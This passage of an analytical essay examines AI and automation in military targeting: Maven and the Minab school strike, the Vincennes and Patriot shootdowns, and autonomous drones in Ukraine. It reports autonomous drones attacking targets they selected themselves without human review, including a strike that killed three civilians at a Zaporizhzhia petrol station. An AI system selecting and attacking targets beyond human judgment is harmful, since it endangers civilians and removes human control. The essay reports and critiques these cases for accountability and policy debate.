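In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, citing officials involved in it. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the officials described a chain of failures: old intelligence, a wrong classification, too little time and heavy reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, gives more detail from Bloomberg. Staff using Maven spent minutes on target lists that had once taken hours to build and check. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the problem at Minab.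 The newsletter's headline overstates AI's role, since the officials named it as one cause among several.

In Bloomberg's account, staff seem to have relied on Maven for a check it was not designed to make, so the problem is not quite automation bias. It could happen even if all the software's recommendations were sound.

In July, CNN had reported another explanation from three sources. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", repeatedly ignored warnings to recheck it. The sources believed this had directly contributed to the strike. One said officials knew within days that the mistake had come from "obviously old info".

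CNN's account seems to conflict with Bloomberg's, because staff are unlikely to have waited for a warning they had already ignored. The alerts may have been in a different program from Maven, or they may have flagged only the age of a record, while staff expected Maven to notice that the building had changed. If hundreds of targets carried the same alert about old data, officials in a hurry could have come to treat it as routine. Neither account mentions a warning that the building was a school.

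Albergotti's sources (former military officials and people familiar with the campaign) blamed human analysts, who they said had failed to notice the changes in satellite images or to enter public information about the school in the database. A simple internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than human analysts can.

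Albergotti's argument is convincing about the origin of the mistake. The entry was out of date before Maven existed, and people had missed the error in several reviews, when they were presumably under less pressure. The argument that AI would have caught it is weaker. Software that searched maps and business listings might well have found the school, but Maven was already in use and did not catch the error. Albergotti also wrote in March, before CNN and Bloomberg reported on the ignored alerts and the reliance on Maven.

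People have made comparable mistakes without AI targeting lists. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with the 2021 Kabul strike and with a 2015 American attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said the military had neglected targeting as a career for two decades while it concentrated on counterterrorism.

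Most likely, people created the error and the fast, software-based process left them fewer chances to find it. How much Maven contributed depends on what commanders would have done without it. If they had struck the same targets just as quickly, the school would probably still have been hit. If they had needed another week to prepare, a reviewer might have checked a recent satellite image.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The reply fairly describes what the military had bought. Palantir later added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". These functions suggest that such a check was technically possible, but they do not prove that it would have worked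 at Minab.

Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian deaths in Afghanistan, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so do not get them. He warned that AI which copies existing military tasks can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions. The new functions also need access to the right information, and could find the 2019 note only if somebody connected the tool that held it. If CNN's sources are right, a warning does little good when officials are free to ignore it. More than 100,000 personnel were using Maven by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), so its checks now affect far more than one command.

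### Cuts to the civilian protection staff

The Pentagon had started to build a separate check before the war. In 2022 it launched a plan to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were and analysing the risks to them before an attack. It also opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had ordered. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had made "lethality" a priority.

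Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut its civilian protection staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No civilian protection official reviewed the Minab site before the attack.

By a rough estimate, those cuts could greatly slow target checks for a campaign of this size. If a reviewer needs one hour to compare a target with recent satellite images and public maps, ten people working 40-hour weeks could check 1,000 targets in two and a half weeks, while one person would need 25 weeks. The hour is an assumption, but even at two hours per target, ten people could have finished in five weeks, and most of the fixed targets had been on file for much longer than that.

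The center also worked on the military's no-strike lists, which record hospitals, schools, mosques and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who led its work on assessing civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped updates to these lists. If the school had been on the list, planners would have had a second record that contradicted the target database.

The old staff might not have found the school in time. Bryant said the no-strike list was well known to be out of date already when he worked there, and the 2019 note had gone unnoticed for years before the cuts. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year, though some of them had worked on the programme and had reason to think well of it. Still, reviewers assigned to look for civilians would have had a better chance of finding the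 school than planners trying to finish a target list.

### The UN findings and the unpublished inquiry

In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of three independent experts, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that the school was clearly recognisable as a civilian building and found no evidence of military use. Hegseth had alleged in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks.

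The mission mainly criticized American forces for taking inadequate precautions, as they had not updated their intelligence or confirmed that the building was a military objective. It considered this worse than negligence, concluding that they had attacked while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school, meaning that it aimed at the building. The mission did not find that the planners knew children were inside.

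Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness, because it depends on what the planners knew. CNN's report would be strong evidence of recklessness, since an officer who dismisses a warning about old data knows the target may be wrong. The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, so it reached its conclusion without the American account. AsiaOne also reports that, according to the mission, the United States had intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This is hard to reconcile with the other accounts, which describe an old entry for a fixed military site. If the intelligence existed, the planners may have made a second mistake about who was there.

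Within two weeks of the attack, Human Rights Watch called for a war crimes investigation. In July its acting Washington director, Nicole Widdersheim, said anything less than a thorough and transparent Pentagon inquiry would be "a whitewash".

The mission reached a similar conclusion about an attack the same day on a sports centre in Lamerd, where missiles scattered tungsten pellets and killed 22 people. Central Command denies striking the town that day.

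The Pentagon's inquiry has been slow. A preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, and a formal investigation had begun by 12 March, Michigan Public reported. On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", Bloomberg reported in *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). About four months after the attack, President Trump still said, "I don't think it was us." Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

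Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account from October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been almost finished for months. The Pentagon still had not released the report by 26 November, nearly nine months after the attack, whereas it had admitted its mistake in Kabul in less than three weeks. The report could settle whether anyone vetted the target and what warnings the staff saw.

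## Automatic air defence on the Vincennes in 1988 and in Iraq in 2003

In Gaza and Iran, software proposed targets and people decided whether to attack them. Air defence systems can also fire on their own, because an incoming missile may leave a crew only seconds to react. Two American systems with this capability have shot down aircraft that posed no threat. In July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes, which carried the Aegis system, destroyed an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. In March and April 2003, Patriot missile batteries in Iraq destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Vincennes crew mistook the airliner for a threat although the ship's computers had tracked it correctly. The Patriot crews accepted their computers' misidentification of the two jets.

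### How Aegis and Patriot classify a track

Both systems keep a track of each moving object, which is a running radar record of its position, altitude, speed and heading. Radar reveals little about what the object is, and operators on the Vincennes could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The systems therefore also send a radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Military aircraft use Mode II codes, while civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III. Mode IV is encrypted and much harder to fake. An aircraft that does not answer may be hostile or may have a broken transponder.

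Aegis can label tracks by rules that the crew enter beforehand. One rule on the Vincennes applied the label "assumed enemy" to unidentified objects flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more, far higher and faster than an Airbus flies. The crew labelled other tracks themselves and had orders to treat everything that took off from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". Aegis can also fire by itself at tracks that fit such rules, but on the Vincennes people carried out every step of the attack on the airliner.

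Patriot does more of the classifying. It compares a track's speed, range, altitude and angle of descent with the profiles of known threats, according to The Cove's *Lessons Learned Blue Blue Air Defence Capabilities*. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), who worked on air defence as an army psychologist for more than 35 years, describes the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which a crew can influence a decision. Engineers adapted this mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more friendly aircraft to mistake for a threat.

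### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off desks in the control room. At 10.17 local time, an Airbus left Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Iran's air force used the same airport. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

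The radar detected the airliner almost at once, 47 nautical miles away. About three minutes later, an operator saw a Mode II code on a display and announced an F-14. Iran had recently moved fighters of that type to Bandar Abbas. The airliner never sent that code. The display showed replies from one area at a time, and the operator had to move that area by hand to follow an aircraft. The area stayed over the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

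One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge this, but nobody else disputed the F-14 label. The ship sent warnings on a military frequency, which airliners do not use, and on the civilian distress frequency, which the pilot was probably too busy to monitor during the climb.

Rogers had told headquarters that the ship would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. He held fire at that distance because the ship had picked up no radar signals from the aircraft. Crew members then reported that it was descending and speeding up. At 10.24 Rogers turned the firing key, and two missiles hit the airliner eight nautical miles from the ship.

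| | What crew members reported | What the ship's tapes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | about 7,800 feet, descending | more than 12,000 feet, climbing |
| Speed | about 445 knots | about 380 knots |
| Identification code | Mode II, military | Mode III only |
| Course | turning toward an American frigate | steady, inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor |

The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first repeated the errors in public, describing a fast, diving aircraft outside its air corridor. When Fogarty's findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the operators had been blamed, not Aegis.

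### Stress, expectation and the altitude reports

Fogarty asked navy medical specialists how trained operators could have mistaken a climbing aircraft for a descending one. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they already expect. The crew had heard warnings of an Iranian attack over the holiday weekend, and most now believed that an F-14 was coming. One sailor made most of the reports that the aircraft was descending. He called them out whenever the internal circuit was free, and was shouting by the end, although his console would have shown a steady climb.

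The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the correct altitude on his console but did not check it. He testified, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people."

The equipment made this mistake easier to make. The large screens that Rogers and the senior officers watched could show an aircraft's identity, course and speed, but not its altitude. To check the altitude, they had to look away from them to a small readout. The Defence Secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

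Other explanations depend less on stress. Fogarty thought the sailor might have read out the range, which really was falling, and that others took it for altitude. The airliner's track number had also changed, from 4474 to 4131, when the ship matched its own track with one from another American frigate, the Sides. Number 4474 then reappeared on a strike aircraft more than 100 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. One operator called up that track for five seconds about two minutes before the launch. The crew's figure of 445 knots is suspiciously close to that aircraft's speed. Fogarty concluded that the data link had not mixed up the two tracks, but a person may have done so.

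A 1992 thesis listed in The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988* sought to explain the shootdown through organisation and context instead of stress. The inquiry also provides some support for this explanation. Rogers had moved his best air defence officer to a new post that included talking to headquarters by radio. The officer in the usual coordinating post was inexperienced and mostly operated a console, so the captain lost a second check on the reports.

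The two commanders who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because even a climbing aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile" and could have attacked from 13,000 feet. But Rogers had already held fire once because he lacked a piece of evidence, so a correct altitude might have made him wait again. The captain of the Sides saw the aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, although it was not flying toward his ship.

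Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if the ship's computers had been his only source of information. This supports the case for trusting a machine's data over the reports of a frightened crew, but it does not show that an automatic weapon would have spared the airliner. That would have depended on the weapon's firing rule. If the rule had been to attack any aircraft that approached from Iran and ignored warnings, the weapon would have destroyed the airliner at any altitude.

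### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's main role was to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Tornado returning from Iraq began descending toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

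*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to a transponder failure and found that the crew had followed procedure. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found more causes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show. An unencrypted code could have provided a second check, but the battery had not loaded the codes. Some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

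The classification rules were also too broad. Programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not on the ones Iraq might have, and a jet descending to land fitted them. If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the army had trained crews to fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

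Commanders then added a human check. They kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone readied them. In April the system reported a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries would then fire automatically. One battery did, and its missile destroyed the F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

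Accounts differ on what the computer was tracking. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, says the jet itself was classified as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, radar interference created a false track where there was nothing, and the interceptor's own seeker detected the jet while searching for the supposed missile. In either case, the standby order left people in control of a switch, but they had little time or information to judge whether to use it.

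According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, Major General Michael Vane, the head of the army's air defence branch, was worried about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation", a form of automation bias. Hawley had warned the army about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles had made commanders confident in the automatic mode. The army then cut training and used less experienced crews. It later taught operators to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that tests still produced similar incidents, particularly when events did not follow the script.

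Hawley argues more broadly that people are bad at watching a reliable machine for the rare moment when it fails. A poorly trained crew then adds almost nothing, and the weapon is in effect fully automatic. A person who is busy at every step may not add much judgment either. On the Vincennes, one operator pressed the button requesting a guidance radar more than 20 times before a colleague completed the authorisation, and none of those steps prompted anyone to check the altitude.

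### Rare errors among thousands of flights

Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas in 2003, and none caused damage or deaths. If Patriot prevented even four deaths, it saved more people than it killed. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a high degree of automation is necessary against a large missile attack because people could not keep up.

Patriot's mistakes were also rare relative to the number of flights. It shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly one per 20,500, though with only two events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 6,000 and one in 170,000. But two of the 11 American Patriot engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

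Both figures are correct because there were so many more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. If F is the number of friendly flights, e the chance of attacking one of them, E the number of enemy missiles and d the share of those that the system engages, the share of engagements that are mistaken is

(F × e) ÷ (F × e + E × d)

In 2003 the share of mistaken engagements was 2 ÷ (2 + 9), or about 18%. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been 0.2% of engagements. If Patriot had been ten times less likely to attack a friendly aircraft, the expected share with nine missiles would still have been about 2%. So the share of mistaken strikes, m in the harm formula, depends on how many real targets there are among everything the weapon examines, as well as on the weapon itself.

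By comparison, the reported error rate of Israel's Lavender software implies that it wrongly flagged about one civilian in 600, about 34 times the rate at which Patriot shot down friendly flights. But errors made up a smaller share of Lavender's list than of Patriot's shootdowns, because Gaza had tens of thousands of militants to find.

The Defense Science Board recommended fixing the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, and giving operators more control. The IFF system had already performed poorly in exercises. Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen eventually. People also made this kind of mistake without relying on Patriot. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

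### Why the results transfer poorly to people on the ground

Patriot's good record against missiles is weak evidence that a machine could tell fighters from civilians. A ballistic missile moves in ways that no airliner does, so its speed and altitude are strong clues to what it is, but a fighter walking down a street moves like anyone else. Unlike airliners, civilians do not carry transponders, and whether a person is a lawful target can change within seconds.

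Air defence crews also usually have less time to decide than forces attacking people on the ground. A crew that waits too long to fire at a real missile may die, which is the best reason for letting a machine act first. Forces attacking people on the ground can often wait, look again or leave the target alone. They may have less time when troops are already under fire, but many of the strikes on homes in Iraq, Syria and Gaza were not emergencies.

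Mistakes are also easier to discover in air defence than on the ground. When an airliner is shot down, its passenger list shows who was aboard, and investigators of both the Airbus and Tornado shootdowns had recorded data. On the ground, attackers may record dead civilians as fighters, as they did at Tokhar in Syria, so a machine that made mistakes just as often there could appear much more accurate.

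The arithmetic of rare errors still applies, and it makes such a machine hard to test. Self-guided attack drones, for instance, may have to rule out many civilians as targets for each fighter they find. To be 95% confident that a weapon attacks fewer than one in 20,500 of the civilians it encounters, its developers would need about 61,500 independent trials without a mistake, in conditions like those of the war in which it will be used.

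## Attack drones in Ukraine, with and without a pilot

Most of the attack drones Russia and Ukraine fly near the front have a human pilot. A typical one is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with an explosive charge and a camera that sends live video to the pilot. Unlike the bomber crew at al-Mansur in 2003, an FPV pilot sees the target up close, uses a far smaller charge and can turn the drone away until the last moment. If a good view and human control were enough to protect civilians, these drones would be among the safest weapons in the war.

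### Civilian casualties near the front

The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine count the victims of short-range drones separately. This category excludes the large drones that fly hundreds of kilometres, according to OHCHR's *Deadly drones* (2025). The first two rows of the table come from UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) and *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026). The July figures come from Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*, and the October figures come from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026).

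| Period | Civilians killed | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 to April 2025 | 395 | 2,635 |
| June 2026 | 89 | 588 |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 |

Short-range drones killed an average of about ten civilians a month up to April 2025. In July 2026, the worst month so far, they killed 111. That average is low partly because both armies had few such drones at the start of the war. Missiles and long-range drones killed more people in July (183), mostly in cities far from the front.

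The monitors count casualties, not attacks, so these figures do not give harm per strike. Pilots presumably send most drones at soldiers and military vehicles, so that rate could be low even in the worst month.

UN Geneva (2025) reported that live video should in theory let a pilot tell a civilian from a soldier, but the monitors' findings suggested otherwise. Their head, Danielle Bell, said people near the front feel hunted while they shop for food, walk their dogs or cycle. According to Global Issues' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025), some operators appear to have deliberately attacked civilians and medical transport, which would be a war crime. In May 2025 a separate UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone attacks on civilians around Kherson, a southern city across the Dnipro from Russian positions, amounted to murder as a crime against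 humanity.

Some of the deaths must be mistakes, because soldiers drive civilian cars and the pilot's video can be poor. Proof that a victim was a civilian does not show what the pilot saw. But mistakes are a weak explanation for attacks on ambulances or for a pattern that lasted months. Russia is not responsible for all the casualties. Up to April 2025, 11% were in Russian-occupied territory, where the monitors have little access and probably miss many.

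In July 2026, Kherson had more civilian casualties than any other Ukrainian city, with 34 dead and 424 injured from all weapons. In October, the monitors recorded six dead and 105 injured in the whole Kherson region, including the city, fewer than in previous months. They think a temporary local ceasefire around Oleshky, across the river, may be part of the reason. While it lasted, they documented no civilian casualties from attacks in the region, but mines, which can't be ordered to stop as pilots can, still caused some. A ceasefire stops lawful attacks as well as unlawful ones, so the lull doesn't show how many of the earlier attacks were deliberate.

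The harm formula used for the earlier wars has no term for deliberate attacks, because it treats every dead civilian as either a mistake or a side effect. Deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians are roughly

D × p × k

where D is the number of drones that pilots send at civilians, p is the chance that a drone hits, and k is the average number of deaths per hit. Better aim lowers collateral harm, but here it raises p, so more people die.

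### Machine guidance at the end of a flight

An FPV drone depends on its radio link. Jamming can cut the link, and so can trees, hills and buildings as the drone descends, which is when the pilot most needs to see. Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack without the link. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software on board finds the same object in each new picture and steers toward it. Until 2026 this was the only way either army used machine vision on a large scale, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

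Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs an average of almost seven drones per hit without autonomous guidance and between one and two with it. Estimates like this depend largely on reports from army units and manufacturers, which both have reasons to overstate the drones' success.

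If the estimate is right, far fewer drones would explode in the wrong place. But 1,000 drones would also hit 750 targets instead of 150. If 100 of those drones were deliberately aimed at civilians and every hit killed one person, the guidance would raise their deaths from 15 to 75.

Terminal guidance, like the laser-guided bombs of 1991, helps a weapon hit the target a person has chosen, so it cannot help if the pilot has mistaken a farmer's van for an army one. A bomber crew can steer a laser-guided bomb away if a child appears, but a drone pilot who has lost the radio link can no longer call off the attack. This loss of control lasts only seconds and will rarely matter in open country, but it could matter in a street.

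Some drones also pick the target, so nobody looks at the particular vehicle or person before the software attacks.

### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, the head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said that drones without pilots had killed Russian soldiers in a test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), the drones flew a programmed route to the front line and switched on an AI mode called "Terminator". The software then searched a chosen area and attacked any target it detected.

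*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) puts the number of drones at ten and quotes Kokhanovskyy: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. *Ukraine* (Toggweiler) adds that the drones destroyed a lorry.

This evidence is weak. The two soldiers were near the front line, so something else, such as artillery, could have killed them before or after the test. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones, and Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) reports that Ukraine's embassy arranged the press conference where he spoke. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents the story as the manufacturer's claim. The claim is still plausible, since the necessary computer costs a few hundred dollars. Kokhanovskyy said it was only a test and that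 Ukraine had never used the method more widely. A Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions.

Any distinction between lawful and unlawful targets in this test came from the people who drew the boundary of the area. Inside it, the software attacked whatever it recognised. That might be lawful if the area held only enemy soldiers who were still fighting, but not if it also held one who was badly wounded or had raised his hands. A civilian who walked in, or a lost Ukrainian patrol, would have been in as much danger as the enemy soldiers.

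The test also did not measure whether the software can spare civilians, because there were presumably none in the field. Even if all ten drones had chosen correctly, ten trials would be too few to rule out an error rate as high as 26%, and that limit would apply only to similar fields. It is unclear how well the drones chose targets compared with human pilots.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

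On 6 July 2026, about six Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. They were Molniyas, which look like model aeroplanes. One hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, scattering fragments, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). The drone killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) says all three had been running for shelter.

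The New York Times reported in August that nobody had been flying the drone. Ukrainian officials and drone experts had examined wreckage from this and other attacks on the city. They believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and that near the end of the flight, software picks out a target there, such as a propane tank. Meduza lists their evidence:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group was transmitting radio signals.
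- They carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia makes for robots and machine vision.
- The computer was not encrypted. It held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed which kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack.

The missing antennas are good evidence that no pilot was in control, but not that the software chose anything, because a cruise missile also flies to a fixed point without a pilot. The terrain pictures are evidence of navigation. Only the code shows that the drone could select a target, and the findings about the code come from Ukraine, a party to the war.

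The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. Identifying the hardware does not establish what the software did. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones that had failed to explode, but the newspaper did not show the remains of the one that killed three people. It is also unknown whether that drone had already picked out a tank when it hit the wall.

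Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the attack and believes that Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) also cites experts who believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no person involved in the final decision. Ukraine is running its own tests in occupied Crimea with systems that select targets, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Nobody had reported deaths from these tests by late August.

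Three deaths in one attack cannot show whether these drones are more or less dangerous to civilians than piloted ones, which killed far more people that month. Comparing them would require knowing how many times each kind was flown.

### Distinction and precautions at the petrol station

The Russian operators chose the petrol station, so they made the first judgment about distinction. A petrol station can be a military objective, for instance if it fuels army lorries, but none of the published findings suggest that this one was. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. That objection would be strongest against a drone that searched a whole city for fuel canisters. These drones were sent to a single station, so the legality of the attack depends mainly on what the operators knew about it.

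The software was built to recognise a type of object. It could not determine who used the fuel, because a propane tank that supplies a block of flats looks the same as one that supplies an army. It also could not assess the tank's military value against the risk to people nearby. Accuracy would not have solved that problem. If the drone had cleared the wall and hit the propane, the explosion might have killed more people than the crash did. Dutch bombs caused deaths this way in Hawija in 2015, when they set off the explosives there.

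Nobody could stop the drones once they were in the air, so the operators had to take precautions before launch. They could have checked the target, chosen an hour when few people were around, or decided not to test an experimental weapon over a large city. If a piloted drone could have reached the station, the duty to take precautions would have favoured using it, since a pilot could have turned it away on seeing people run past. Ukrainian jamming may have ruled that out, but the operators could still have waited or not attacked the station.

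The developers could also, in principle, have programmed the drones to break off an attack if they detected a person near the tank. Maven's software was detecting people in drone video in 2017. A drone that broke off would then need somewhere harmless to crash, which is hard to find in a city. Nothing in the investigators' published findings suggests that the Molniyas had such a function.

A pilot would have helped the people below only if he wanted to spare them. Around Kherson, pilots with live video had seen people on bicycles and in cars and attacked them anyway.

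Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the case exposes a gap in criminal law, which generally requires proof that someone intended a specific crime. The operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Lawyers who think existing law is enough reply that whoever launches the drone remains responsible for taking precautions. That argument fits Zaporizhzhia fairly well because the operators chose the place, and if it was not a lawful target, they were at fault before the software did anything.

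The gap is wider for a drone that searches a large area where nobody can see what it attacks, as was the case near Bakhmut. Even then, some evidence may survive. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia recovered code and pictures from a drone's wreckage, which is more than outsiders have from any of the American strikes in Somalia.

In November 2026, a UN conference of 128 states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons, after Russia rejected the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Nearly 100 countries had wanted talks on a binding ban, which the United States also opposed (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

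### Weapon accuracy and political systems

The attacks around Kherson illustrate a broader argument by two researchers in Bonn, Bales and Mutschler. In *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, they hold that a state's political system determines whether accurate weapons spare civilians. Voters, courts and a free press can hold an elected government to account for civilian deaths. An autocrat has less to fear from them and can use the same accuracy to punish a population. They describe a Russian cruise missile that destroys a power substation in Mykolaiv and leaves the apartment blocks around it standing. The strike may kill nobody and so appear harmless in a casualty count, but the people in those blocks lose their heat, light and water.

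Bales and Mutschler's main case is the air war in Yemen, where Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates carried out more than 25,000 air raids between 2015 and 2022. Over a third hit civilian sites such as farms, markets, fishing boats and water plants. Researchers could not identify the target in another 39%, so civilian sites made up more than half of the identified targets. Bales and Mutschler think that bombing most of these places with unguided weapons would have seemed a waste of resources, and that accurate weapons made it practical.

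The article's best evidence is a comparison between Yemen and Syria. Saudi and Emirati aircraft also flew against Islamic State in Syria, but they used American intelligence and operated under American targeting rules and control, and their strikes concentrated more narrowly on military targets. The same air forces fought in both wars, so accuracy alone cannot explain the difference. But the wars also differed, because in Yemen the two governments were fighting for their own aims against an enemy that controlled much of the country, and they had more to gain from making life there unbearable.

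The theory has difficulty explaining Gaza, since Israel holds competitive elections and its campaign killed an enormous number of civilians. Bales and Mutschler reply that Israeli democracy has weakened, and note that V-Dem, a project that rates political systems, has downgraded it. That may be part of the explanation, but the high command loosened its rules within hours of the Hamas attack, much faster than a political system changes. And if every democracy that kills many civilians counts as an eroding one, it is hard to imagine a case that would disprove the theory.

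UN monitors reported that Ukrainian forces also attacked electricity infrastructure in occupied territory in 2026, though in October the monitors described much larger Russian attacks across Ukraine.

The Yemen case suggests that outside pressure can restrain even an autocracy. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, foreign governments and the press paid closer attention to the war, and attacks on civilians declined for a time. They rose again when UN monitoring weakened, although Saudi Arabia's political system stayed the same throughout. The rise is unlikely to be an artefact of the counting, because less monitoring would normally lower the recorded toll.

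## The argument that machines would judge better than soldiers

Around Kherson, human pilots with live video attacked people on bicycles. Supporters of autonomous weapons start from conduct like this. They argue that a machine should be measured against real soldiers, who commit abuses and make mistakes, and not against perfect ones. The best-known version of the argument dates from 2010 and comes from the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. It has five steps:

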